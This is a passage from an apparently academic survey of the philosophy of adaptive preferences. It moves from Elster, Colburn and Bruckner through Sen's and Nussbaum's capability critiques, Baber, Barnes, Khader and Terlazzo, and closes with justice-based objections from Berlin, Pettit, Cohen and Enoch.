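An interviewer could look for this kind of mismatch by asking people why they prefer what they prefer. But Zimmerman objects that Bovens concentrates on the content of preferences and so overlooks important kinds of adaptation. Colburn (2011) agrees in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*. The woman whose family kept her out of school may sincerely believe that girls have no use for schooling. Her preferences and her reasons fit together because both have adapted. Bovens can explain the problem with partial adaptation much better than the problem with this kind of thorough adaptation.

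Colburn looks instead at how a preference is formed. He calls an influence covert if the person is necessarily unaware that it explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he saw that he despised them only because he could not reach them. Some advertising works similarly, by creating an unconscious link between a product and something else. The link would look ridiculous if the buyer noticed it. Covert influence undermines autonomy because the person has not decided on the preference for herself. Someone who plans her character knows what she is doing, so the influence on her preferences is not covert.

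This suggests an easier test than reopening the options. We can explain to the person how her preference came about and see whether she keeps it. This test covers some cases that Bovens misses. If the woman who never went to school learned that her parents praised ignorance in girls because they could not afford the fees, she might change her mind.

But many people know why they gave up on something and still do not want it. The farmer's wife who stopped wanting land because the law forbids her to own any knows the cause. On Colburn's account her preference can be autonomous, though he allows that something may still be wrong with the situation of someone like her. He also leaves open whether being free of covert influence is enough to make a preference someone's own. Someone who has failed to change her desires by effort might also decide to have an expert change them without her noticing.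 Colburn would still count this as character planning, because she made the decision openly.

Donald Bruckner is more sympathetic to adapted preferences. People's preferences depend on their past choices in many ways, and this is not normally considered irrational. He argues that adapted preferences deserve the same presumption in their favour. Like other preferences, they give a person some reason to act, which other reasons may outweigh. A preference does not give her such a reason if she would not endorse it on reflection.

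The kind of reflection Bruckner needs is hard to specify. People sometimes endorse plainly irrational preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If he required them to know everything relevant about every alternative, hardly any preference would pass. Bruckner admits that the idea needs more work. He also denies that a talented person wastes her life if she aims very low to avoid disappointment, and some readers will find this hard to accept.

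A deeper problem is that when people reflect on their preferences, they use values that may also have adapted. The woman who sees no point in schooling for girls will probably endorse her lack of interest in it. Bruckner gives others good reason not to bully or ridicule her, but he does not show that her family was entitled to keep her at home. Breakey accepted much the same limit on his own defence of adaptation.

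The disagreement may partly come from confusing whether a preference is rational with whether it contributes to the person's wellbeing. In *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, Costella thinks this confusion is why most scholars have followed Elster in requiring a rational preference to be autonomous. A man who, for bad reasons, talks himself out of wanting a promotion may be happier as a result. Elster and Bovens can be right that his thinking has gone wrong even if Layard and De Neve are right that he is better off.

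### Whether adaptation is the problem at all

Most philosophers think that preferences matter in morality, politics and judging how well someone's life is going. Adaptive preferences look like an exception, so philosophers have adjusted their theories to deal with them. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

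The argument works by considering what might be wrong with such preferences. Some philosophers think they lack autonomy, others that they lead people away from what is really good for them, and others that they arise in bad conditions. But a preference can be adaptive without having any of these faults, and it can have any of them without being adaptive. Some invented cases show the pattern:

| Supposed fault | Adapted preference without it | Preference with it that has not adapted |
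|---|---|---|
| The person did not form it for herself | An athlete with a ruined knee deliberately takes up coaching and grows to love it | A rich shopper wants a car because an advertiser manipulated him |
| It leads her away from what is good for her | A boy takes up the clarinet because the school has run out of violins, and comes to prefer it | An heir who could do anything wants only to gamble |
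| It arose in bad conditions | People in a pleasant inland town prefer lakes to the sea | A prisoner treated with cruelty wants a revenge he cannot get |

If the supposed faults really are faults, the preferences in the right-hand column are suspect even though none of them has adapted. Nothing seems wrong with the preferences in the middle column, which have adapted. In each row, the fault explains whatever is wrong without any appeal to adaptation.

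This argument is convincing against anyone who treats adaptation as a defect in itself. A government that discounted the answers of everyone who had adapted would have to ignore the clarinet player and the coach. Adaptation can still be a warning sign. If people with very few options are more likely to have been misled or discouraged, an official who finds that they want nothing else has reason to look more closely, even if the adaptation is not itself the problem.

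But Dorsey's argument does much less damage to Elster's original complaint about justification, which depends on the villagers' wants having adapted to the fence. The landowner's defence of his fence is circular because the fence caused the wants he relies on, whether or not those wants are also irrational or bad for the villagers. The rich shopper's want for a car may be worse in other ways, but the fence did not cause it, so citing it would not be circular in the same way.

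If this is right, Elster's exemption for character planning is too broad. Suppose the villagers gave up fruit deliberately, on Stoic principles, and are glad they did. They formed their own wants, but in response to the fence, and the landowner still cannot use those wants to show that he was entitled to put it up. Dorsey is right that their preferences need not be defective.

The circularity also has limits. The boy took up the clarinet only because there were too few violins, but his love of it is still a good reason for the school to give him clarinet lessons now. It is not a reason to refuse violins to next year's pupils.

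### Treating the unavailable as worse

Eftekhari (2021) replies to Dorsey in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, published in *Utilitas*. Eftekhari agrees that only some adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that these involve a particular error of reasoning that comes from the adaptation.

The account separates a person's judgement of each feature of an option from her overall judgement about what to do. Suppose she is choosing between a car that uses little fuel and one with a more elegant interior, and fuel matters more to her because she has a long commute. If she learns that she cannot buy the efficient car, it makes sense for her to buy the elegant one, because whether an option is available properly affects what she should do overall. But it does not make sense for her to decide that the other car was never very efficient, or that fuel no longer matters much when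 her commute is as long as before. Eftekhari's general point is that an option's being unavailable is not the right sort of reason to change one's view of its qualities or how much they matter.

Eftekhari accepts that some people will keep pursuing a hopeless aim because abandoning it would betray their deepest values. People who do give up need not be making a mistake, provided they change their plans without persuading themselves that what they lost was worthless. The athlete who takes up coaching can still think that competing was wonderful.

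Eftekhari's argument meets Dorsey's challenge for at least some preferences. The manipulated shopper and the gambling heir may have gone wrong in many ways, but neither has mistaken "I can't have it" for "it isn't any good". Only someone responding to a lack of options can make that mistake, so adaptation helps explain what is wrong with the preferences that result.

It is less clear how many deprived people make this error. Someone who has never had an option may never have formed a view of its qualities, in which case she has not changed her view for a bad reason. Long deprivation can also change the facts behind a judgement. A family whose taps are dry every evening may move its washing to the morning and arrange its working hours to suit. After some years, evening water is less useful to the family, and its members are right to say so, even though the shortage caused the whole change.

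Tastes are also a difficulty for Eftekhari, who assumes that people have reasons for caring more about one feature than another, as the driver's commute gives her a reason. In Holton's harder version of the fable, the fox has lost his taste for sweet things. He has no false view of the grapes, and he may never have had a reason for liking sweetness.

Eftekhari also criticizes the reasoning of the people who have adapted, while Elster objected to someone else using their contentment to try to justify things. If the landowner convinced the villagers that fruit was as good as ever but kept the gate locked, he would correct their mistake without coming any closer to justifying the fence.

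## The objection from what contented people lack

If the landowner's orchard was the villagers' only source of fruit, some of them will get scurvy, however little they now care for fruit. We don't need to know how they lost their taste for it to see that they are worse off. Sen's objection to satisfaction as a measure of justice starts from facts like this about what contented people lack, whereas Elster's starts from how their wants were formed.

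In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, a paper mainly about how families bargain over work and food, Sen (1987) first answers a claim that some scholars had made about rural India. They said that a typical village woman who is asked about her own welfare finds the question unintelligible or answers it for her family, so the idea of personal welfare may not apply to her. Sen accepts that this often happens but rejects the conclusion. Women's sense of themselves as individuals varies even within traditional societies, and politics or paid work can change it sharply. A woman who thinks only of her family is also likely to put up with a smaller share of the food and medical care, so her attitude helps keep the division unequal. Sen writes that inequality often survives by "making allies out of the deprived". Hunger and illness also harm her whether or not she has any view about her welfare.

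Sen then turns to utilitarianism. People who have always lived with inequality may be used to it, may not know that society could change, or may think the existing order legitimate. It makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, since "cutting desires to shape" saves them from disappointment. As a result, their deprivation hardly shows in a measure of happiness or fulfilled desire. But they are still underfed or overworked, and Sen thinks this counts against the measure, not against the claim that they are deprived.

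Sen's argument requires only that low expectations can make someone happier without making her any better fed. She need not be irrational or deceiving herself, and Sen agrees with Breakey's Stoics that lowering one's hopes can be sensible. His argument therefore covers character planning, which Elster exempts, as well as people who never wanted anything better.

Early death is the clearest example. Women tend to outlive men where both get similar food and medical care, and Sen reports that Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while poorer countries had only 97. With the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. These figures don't measure how satisfied the survivors were. A wellbeing economist could count the deaths as lost years of happy life, but would have to find them in population records, because satisfaction surveys cover only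 living people.

Hunger that does not kill is harder to argue about. A strict hedonist can say that hunger is bad only because it hurts and leads to illness and worry, so nothing is wrong if a woman really suffers none of these. Sen has no proof that the hedonist is mistaken and relies on readers agreeing that an undernourished woman is deprived, whatever she feels. Most readers probably will agree.

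### What people are able to do and be

Sen proposes to assess wellbeing by functionings and capabilities instead of happiness. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as reading or appearing in public without shame, and a capability is the real ability to achieve one. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who cannot afford food both go hungry, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished.

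Capabilities also differ from resources. Suppose two households each get 4 hours of water a day, but one has a storage tank and the other is an old man living alone who cannot carry a full bucket. Only the first can wash in the evening. A publicity campaign by the water company could raise both households' satisfaction scores without enabling either to do anything more than before.

Sen separates a person's wellbeing from her agency, meaning her success in pursuing whatever goals she has. A mother who gives most of her food to her children may be achieving exactly what she wants. She is doing well by a measure of fulfilled desire but badly by a measure of nourishment. Sen thinks both facts matter, and that it is a mistake to treat the mother's success as evidence that she is well fed.

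Sen acknowledges that functionings are diverse and have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much weight to give literacy relative to health. Layard and De Neve instead leave that decision to each respondent.

Adaptation can also affect capability measures, as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns points out in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. If a community lists the capabilities it considers important, people with low aspirations may leave off things they think they could never have. A person may also pass up a real opportunity because she has learned that it is not for people like her. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. An official who checked only whether they could stay would attribute the difference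 to free choice.

### Nussbaum's cases

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed Sen's approach after talking to poor women in India. Her chapter *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water in their village. They had apparently felt no anger about this. They knew no other way of living, and did not think of their conditions as unhealthy or of themselves as malnourished. Then a government consciousness-raising programme encouraged them to look critically at how they lived. By the time Nussbaum met them, they kept flies off their food and washed more often. When she asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." They were also protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health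 visitor.

Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and refused to promote them. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not complain about any of this or spend energy getting upset, because she thought this was how things were and would be. Vasanti, as Breakey stresses, did think her husband's beatings were bad, but she lacked the idea that they violated her rights. She eventually left him, and now helps other women report violence to the police.

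Nussbaum distinguishes between such women realising that their situation is bad and realising that they have a right to something better. Vasanti knew all along that her situation was bad, but the women in Andhra Pradesh did not realise that theirs was. Until a woman realises that she has a right to something better, she may hate how someone treats her and still make no demands.

The programme in Andhra Pradesh is a problem for anyone who would judge it by satisfaction. Nussbaum reports that the women's discontent had "gone way up", but also that they were happy with the improvements and would not go back. Nobody surveyed their life satisfaction before and after. If their satisfaction fell, an official who saw only the scores would conclude that the programme had done harm, and might close it. Elster's villagers were also more frustrated after industry arrived, and they did not want to go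 back either.

Nussbaum's evidence is a handful of conversations, and her account of the women's earlier attitudes dates from after those attitudes had changed. The cases illustrate how adaptation might work but cannot show how common it is.

### Goods that governments owe people whatever they want

Nussbaum uses cases like these to argue for a list of central capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens up to some minimum level. The list includes a life of normal length, bodily health, freedom from violence and the ability to plan one's own life. Her main argument is that lacking one of these matters in itself, not only because the person minds. Even if a government could reliably accustom everyone to a very low standard of living, she says, people could still ask whether that standard was good or right.

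This objection differs from Elster's, because he distrusts a want for how it formed, whatever the want is for. Nussbaum thinks his view condemns far too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to fly like birds or play professional basketball. Most of them later drop these ambitions because they are out of reach, often without deciding to, and are probably better off for it. Nobody has a right to be a great singer, but to explain why it was different for people under feudalism to give up hope of political equality, Elster "needs something he doesn't give us", namely a theory of which goods people have a right to.

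Elster and Nussbaum also disagree about people who never wanted anything better. Elster's fox wanted the grapes first and then gave them up. Most of the women who interest Sen and Nussbaum grew up without what they now lack, or heard from childhood that it was not for them. Nussbaum thinks this difference doesn't matter, because a preference against a central capability is a bad guide to policy however it formed.

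Her criticism works against Elster's claim that adaptive preferences lack autonomy, but not against his argument about justification. The landowner uses the villagers' contentment to justify his fence, whereas nobody uses the failed opera singer's contentment to justify keeping her off the stage. The landowner's reasoning is circular whether or not anyone lists fruit as a central good.

Nussbaum's argument also risks being circular. She hopes that people from many cultures will come to agree on her list, which would help to justify it. But if she sets aside the views of anyone who does not value what is on the list, agreement is guaranteed. She can reply that the list rests mainly on an independent argument about what a decent human life requires, and that people's wants play only a supporting role. She does not want to drop that role altogether, because she thinks respect for people includes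 giving some weight to what they want. She therefore rejects what she calls platonism, the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good, and it matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not go back.

Critics call this approach paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. They say outsiders have no business telling Indian village women what to want. Nussbaum replies that governments should aim to give people capabilities and let them decide whether to use them, as a clinic makes care available without forcing anyone to see a doctor. She adds that tradition and intimidation can suppress even the desire for liberty, so a government that refuses to question what people already want may sound democratic while protecting those who intimidated them.

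The reply works better against the charge of coercion than against the charge of presumption. If a village asks for a road and gets a clinic, nobody has to use the clinic, but the village still has no road. Nussbaum also admits that the kind of choice she values involves critical reflection, which plays little part in many people's lives.

### Making the best of bad options

The philosopher Harriet Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that Nussbaum has misread the women, most of whom never had adapted preferences. In Baber's view, they wanted better lives, believed with good reason that they could not have them, and avoided tormenting themselves about it.

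Baber's argument depends on separating preference from desire. Critics of utilitarianism, she says, think of a desire as a craving that causes frustration when it goes unmet. A preference, in her sense, is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information. Someone can have a preference without feeling anything. Baber gives her own diet as an example. She has stopped craving bread and cheese but still has a preference for them, because she would eat them at once if they did not make her gain weight. The fox also kept its preference, since it would have jumped for the grapes if they had come within reach.

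Vasanti's case fits this well. In Baber's account, she ranked the possibilities like this:

| Outcome, from best to worst for Vasanti | Did she think she could have it? | Could she in fact? |
|---|---|---|
| A home and no beatings | No | Yes, with the family she grew up in |
| A home and occasional beatings | Yes | Yes |
| No beatings but no home | Yes | Yes |

She stayed because she expected to end up on the street if she left. When she learned that her family would take her back, she went. Her ranking of the options had not changed, only her information about them. Baber says the same of Jayamma, who would have taken a better job if anyone had offered her one.

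For contrast, Baber describes people whose preferences probably did change. In 1973 bank robbers in Stockholm held several employees hostage in a vault. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and later became friends with one of them. Unlike Ehnmark, who was not eager to be rescued, the women in Nussbaum's stories eagerly took better options when they came along. Baber takes this as evidence that the women had preferred those options from the start.

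If this is right, preference utilitarians can explain why Jayamma is badly off. She prefers a better job and doesn't have one. They can also explain why it is better to improve someone's life than to reconcile her to it. Giving up hope spares Jayamma some frustration, but a better job would do that and also satisfy her preference.

But Baber's defence of utilitarianism does not extend to satisfaction scores. If Jayamma has trained herself not to mind, she may well tell an interviewer that she is satisfied, and her answer will not show that she would leave the kiln tomorrow for better pay. On Baber's view, an official has to find out what people would choose from a wider range of options, and asking whether they are satisfied does not reveal this. Baber and Sen disagree about why a contented woman at the kiln is badly off, but both need evidence other than her contentment to show that she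 is.

It is hard to tell from the stories whether Baber or Nussbaum is right about the women's psychology, because both would expect a woman to take a better option once she believed in it. Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed rights with the women and so can only speculate about what they thought, but Baber is also guessing what they would have said before the programme. Survey evidence fits both views too. Baber cites figures in which the share of women in Nigeria who said a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local rules and had not known that other people lived by different ones. But they may have sincerely accepted the rules and then changed their minds, as Nussbaum would expect.

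Baber's account is least convincing when people do not take the better option. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who got small business loans, which should have given them some independence, and still preferred to remain subordinate to men. It argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber satisfactorily explains this preference. Baber could answer that a loan brings income but not respect from neighbours, so obedience may still be the best package available to them. That is plausible, but if she can always add a hidden disadvantage to explain why a woman refuses independence, no refusal would count against her view.

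She also finds talk of adaptive preferences "patronizing and insulting", because it implies that poverty has damaged women's minds and that they need educated visitors to repair them. She says that poor women need money, roads, electricity and policing, and that consciousness-raising is a humiliating waste. But she also says the women in Andhra Pradesh started to protest because they learned what was possible. A cash grant would not have taught them that, so she needs a version of the programme too, though a more modest one.

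Treating a woman as rational does not guarantee that she will be respected, either. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion, described a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought that she had adapted, and tended to see her attitude as rational and free, but some also tended to blame her for what was happening.

### Contentment with disability

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes a related complaint in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not want to be non-disabled. If a theory lists health and full use of the senses among the central goods, a blind woman who says this prefers a life without a central good. Anyone who applies the theory must call her preference adaptive and set it aside. Because the theory already implies that blindness is bad for her, nothing she says about her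 own life can count as evidence that it isn't.

Barnes compares disability with sexuality. Being gay can make life harder, but people don't usually treat a gay man's contentment with being gay as a sign that something has gone wrong, because his sexuality is part of who he is. Barnes would distrust a preference that grew out of a wrong done to the person, such as a kidnap victim's liking for captivity. She thinks a disability is normally a fact about the person, like sexuality, and that people who value their disabled lives deserve the same trust as the gay man.

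Dismissing what disabled people say can have serious consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* reports that the assumption that disability makes people badly off has played a part in denying life-saving treatment to disabled infants. It has also led health planners to value disabled people's lives less when setting priorities.

Jessica Begon defends the capability approach against Barnes in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). She thinks the term "adaptive preference" covers two faults. A preference may be a bad guide to what would be good for the person, or to what justice entitles her to. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be entirely rational and doing what is best by her own values in a terrible situation. Her preference is still a bad guide to how much food she is entitled to, so a government can refuse to cut her ration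 without suggesting that she is confused.

Begon also uses a different test from Nussbaum, who asks whether people value the central capabilities. Begon asks only whether they had those capabilities when they formed their preferences. If someone has had economic independence and rejected it, their view of its importance counts, but a preference formed without it is not evidence that it is unimportant. This avoids the circularity in Nussbaum's account, because people can reject a capability on the list and still have a say in what belongs there.

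Most disabled people pass the test, according to Begon, because the central capabilities are more general than Barnes supposes. A deaf person who signs can communicate, and a blind person can have a rich sensory life through touch. They often lack access to jobs, schools and public buildings, but few say they are content with that. Begon treats chronic pain and severe paralysis differently, because they take away central capabilities however well society is organized. She would not let the contentment of people with these conditions determine what governments owe them, but she would not call them irrational.

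This meets much of Barnes's objection, but only because Begon reads the list generously. If "using the senses" meant using all five, every deaf person would fall short of it. Somebody has to choose how to read the list, and Barnes worries that it will be people who are not disabled. Begon also admits that, on her reading, if a society removed every barrier that deaf people face, none of them would have a claim in justice to a cure, even if they badly wanted one.

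### Two accounts that try to avoid disrespect

The philosophers Serene Khader and Rosa Terlazzo both want to criticise the conditions in which deprived people form their preferences without insulting those people, but they take nearly opposite approaches.

Khader set out her account in a 2011 book. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains, she calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

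1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life.
2. She formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. She might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and had experience of better conditions.

The definition does not require the person to be irrational, deceived or lacking in autonomy. Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague so that people from different cultures can agree on it. Development workers who suspect an adaptive preference must then work out with the people concerned what flourishing would mean for them and what hinders it.

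She warns these workers about three mistakes. They may treat a lack of options as a fault in someone's psychology, as Baber accuses Nussbaum of doing. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV by having unprotected sex because she would lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refused. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

The discussion is supposed to answer the charge of paternalism, since nobody imposes a finished plan. It does so fairly well for people who turn out to want flourishing, but Khader admits that some do not and that these are hard cases for her. She also allows that some adaptive preferences are rational and that outsiders should respond to these by changing only the conditions. The reviewer objects that nothing then seems to be wrong with the preference, and that it would be clearer to say the woman made a reasonable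 choice in a bad situation.

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, looks at the options a person had and puts no requirement on what she chose. A preference is sufficiently autonomous if the person has reflected on it while genuinely valuable alternatives were open to her, even if she prefers a life that others think is bad. If she had no valuable alternatives, the fault lies in her circumstances. The account doesn't treat any way of life as one that nobody could freely choose.

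A community in India provides a case on which the two accounts disagree. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts Uma Narayan's description of the Sufi Pirzadi women, who live in relative seclusion at home and wear veils in public. They know that seclusion severely limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also say that it brings them a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. Suppose that one of them prefers to stay in seclusion, and that the rest of her story goes in one of four ways:

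| Her situation | Khader's definition | Terlazzo's account |
|---|---|---|
| She has never had another way to live. She is healthy, has close friends and has learned a good deal at home. | Not adaptive: it does not conflict with basic flourishing | Adaptive: she had no valuable alternatives |
| She has never had another way to live. Seclusion keeps her from a doctor she badly needs, but she would stay in seclusion even if she were free to leave. | Not adaptive: better conditions would not change it | Adaptive: she had no valuable alternatives |
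| She has never had another way to live. Seclusion keeps her from a doctor, and she would give it up if she could. | Adaptive | Adaptive |
| She had a real chance to study and support herself in a city, thought it over and stayed. | Not adaptive: she kept it in better conditions | Not adaptive: she chose it over valuable alternatives |

The accounts disagree about the healthy woman because Khader asks whether her life is going badly, while Terlazzo asks whether she could have led a different one. Khader's development worker would talk to her, conclude that her life was unfamiliar but not deprived, and leave her preference alone. On Terlazzo's account, her preference does not yet show what she would choose for herself, so there is reason to open a college or provide transport to see what she does.

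They disagree about the woman who needs a doctor because Khader counts what she would do if she had alternatives, while Terlazzo requires that she actually have them. Khader's answer is hard to check, since nobody can be sure what the woman would do until she has the chance. It also depends on how Khader words the third condition. In another passage of the book, which LibreTexts quotes, Khader asks whether the person would have formed the preference in better conditions. The woman grew up in seclusion and would now refuse to leave it, but she might never have wanted it if she had grown up in a city. By that wording, her preference is adaptive after all.

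What is good for her is similarly complicated. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder from the standpoint of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another. Some experiences change people so much that they no longer share their earlier selves' standards. An official who offers the secluded woman a new life may therefore be unable to say without qualification that it would be better for her.

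An advantage of Terlazzo's account is that an official can apply it without judging the woman's choice. But the official still has to judge which alternatives are valuable, so the outsider's values come in at a different point. The account also seems to pick out too many preferences. A poor farmer who has never had any choice about how to live may want clean water and enough food for her children. By Terlazzo's test, these wants are no more autonomous than a want for seclusion, yet nobody would discount them.

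One remedy is to set a preference aside only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person formed it without valuable alternatives. The farmer's wants and the healthy woman's preference for seclusion would then count in full. But the official would have to set aside the preference of the woman who needs a doctor, even though she says, perhaps truthfully, that she would stay in any case.

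## The objection that contentment does not settle a grievance

An official who wonders whether the secluded woman would be better off near a doctor is asking what would be good for her. The woman may also have a grievance. If the state runs clinics for everyone except women like her, it has failed in a duty to her, and her getting used to this does not fulfil that duty.

A person with a grievance has what philosophers call a claim. Someone holds a claim against someone else, and it is a claim to something in particular. A lender, for example, has a claim against a borrower to £100. If the lender stops minding about the money, or forgets that he lent it, the borrower still has to pay, because the claim is to the money, however the lender feels about it. Satisfaction can settle other claims. A hotel that promises guests satisfaction or their money back owes a satisfied guest no refund. According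 to the objection from justice, claims against slavery, underpayment and violence are like the lender's, so the victim's satisfaction does not meet them.

### The contented slave

Suppose a slave says he does not want to leave his master's estate. Assume he means it, and is not saying it only because any other answer would be dangerous.

In a 1958 lecture, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. On that definition, a slave who wants to go into town can be freed if the master unlocks the gate or if the slave stops wanting to go. Berlin gave up the definition when he republished the lecture in 1969, because it implied that a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want only what he already allowed. He now held that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to him, whether or not he wants to go through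 them.

Berlin had criticised the Stoics on similar grounds in the lecture itself. He compared killing off one's desires to ending the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg instead of healing the wound. He accepted that learning to want less may make someone happier or more secure, but denied that it makes him politically freer. So even if Layard and De Neve are right about how happy the slave is, that does not give his master an answer to the complaint that he is keeping a man locked up.

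The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that Berlin should have gone further. Suppose the slave still wants to go into town, and flatters his master until the master leaves the gate open. If the slave can't become free by adapting to the master's wishes, Pettit says, he can't become free by ingratiating himself with the master either. He is free only if nobody has the power to shut the gate whenever they like. The three definitions give different answers about whether a slave is free to go into town:

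| The slave's situation | No obstacle to his desires | The gate is open | Nobody can shut it at will |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to go and the gate is locked | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| He has stopped wanting to go and the gate is locked | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| He wants to go and has charmed the master into opening the gate | Free | Free | Unfree |
| He has no master and nothing stops him going | Free | Free | Free |

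Pettit's extension is more controversial than Berlin's original point. When the slave stops wanting to leave, only his mind changes, but when he charms his master, he is actually let out. If he goes into town every Sunday, he has gained something that a slave who never leaves lacks, and it seems natural to call it freedom of movement. Pettit can reply that the slave has gained only the option of going into town for as long as his master likes him, and that he must constantly watch his manners to keep it. This is a good reason to think he is still a slave, but it may not show that he is no freer than before.

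The slave's grievance doesn't depend on how we use the word "freedom". If his complaint is that another man owns him, neither his contentment nor his master's kindness removes what he has a right to complain about. Pettit's case also shows that surveys can miss this grievance. A slave who has charmed his master may be very satisfied, and may have got what he wanted all along, so checking for adaptive preferences would not reveal anything wrong.

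### Tiny Tim's wheelchair

A person can have a claim of justice even if nobody has wronged them. Tiny Tim, the boy in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, is poor and cannot walk without a crutch, but he is remarkably cheerful. We can think his society should help him get around even if nobody injured him.

Equality of welfare, a theory that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin examined in *What Is Equality?* (1981), has trouble explaining this. It says that a government should move resources between people until no further transfer would make them more equal in welfare. Arneson, in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, calls it a utilitarian version of egalitarianism. If welfare means happiness, Tim already has more of it than most people, including the rich and miserable Scrooge, so the theory would have Tim's family send money to Scrooge.

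The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed with Dworkin that this is the wrong result. Egalitarians who hear that a man's legs are paralysed want to give him a wheelchair before they have asked how miserable the paralysis makes him, and they would not refuse Tim one on learning that he is happy. Replacing equal welfare with equal opportunity for welfare does not help, because Tim's sunny temperament means he needs very little to be happy, and so he has plenty of opportunity as well. Cohen did allow that other people may have more urgent needs. If Tim lived among able-bodied people who were wretched and easy to help, it might be right to help them first, but his happiness alone is not a decisive reason to refuse him.

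A welfarist will argue that if Tim would be just as happy without the money, and someone else would be happier with it, then refusing him seems to harm nobody. Critics can respond in several ways.

One reading is that Tim is worse off because he cannot get around, which is essentially Sen's objection to utility. If so, his case counts against measuring welfare by satisfaction, but not against welfarism.

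A welfarist who cares only about happiness can say that governments give out wheelchairs without checking whether each recipient is unhappy. On this view, disability usually makes people unhappy, and finding the exceptions would cost too much. Cohen found this unpersuasive, and it seems to misstate our reasons for providing wheelchairs. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* know without any costly inquiry that Tiny Tim is happy, yet hardly any of them conclude that he should go without a wheelchair.

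The most radical response is that Tim may have a claim even if he is no worse off on any measure. This is easier to believe when an employer secretly underpays a wealthy monk by £2,000 that the monk would never have spent. The employer has wronged him without making his life go worse. Welfarists can explain this by the good effects of a general rule that employers pay what they promised. But the monk's complaint is that the employer kept his money, and he would have the same complaint if no other employer ever heard about it.

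Cohen thought that feelings mattered too. He imagined that the man with paralysed legs can move his arms better than most people, but that they hurt badly afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Because the man can move his arms, a theory that compensates only for missing resources or abilities has trouble explaining why he should get the medicine. Cohen concluded that justice is concerned with pain as well as with missing resources and abilities. A government that followed him would still ask people how they feel and help those in pain, but it would not dismiss a person's other claims because they said they felt good.

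Expensive tastes raise a similar problem. John Rawls imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without fine wines and exotic dishes. To make them equally satisfied, the government would have to give the second more money. Rawls thought the wine lover has no claim to the extra money, because people can reasonably be expected to take some responsibility for what they want. The contented poor, by contrast, cost little to satisfy, so a policy of equal satisfaction would give them less, even if they learned to live on beans because someone else had taken the other food.

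### Preferences that injustice has shaped

In the last example, an injustice caused the modest tastes that later seem to excuse it. Enoch argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) that this kind of history matters in itself. He discusses a woman in a very conservative community who half starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to do this, and she approves of her preference.

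Enoch asks what could make an oppressed woman's preference to go hungry for her husband less than fully her own. The preference doesn't conflict with her deeper values, but if that were enough to make it her own, she would become more autonomous as her oppression became more complete. The harm to her can't explain it alone, because another woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expects it, and nothing about that choice suggests a lack of autonomy. Someone could also use unjust means to give a person better preferences, and those would not be fully her own either.

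He concludes that her preference is suspect because injustice towards her helped to produce it, so when she acts on it she is letting her oppressors shape her life. Elster's fox is different because the vine is too high but nobody has wronged him. If the fox had been entitled to grapes within easy reach, and Aesop had moved them for the sake of his story, the fox's new dislike of grapes would be suspect in the same way as the woman's wish to go hungry.

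Several qualifications make the theory more plausible. The injustice has to affect the preference in the right way. A kidnapper might lock a man in a room with only a piano, and the man might still love playing after his release. Enoch thinks this love can be entirely his own, though he admits he cannot say exactly what distinguishes the case. Autonomy also comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it shaped the preference. And a person can make a suspect preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

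If society has wronged nearly everyone, as some theories of justice hold, then few of our preferences are fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this but says the worry is about politics, not his theory. That is partly fair, but it makes the theory harder to use. An official who believes that most preferences are somewhat compromised needs to know how much is too much, and Enoch offers no threshold.

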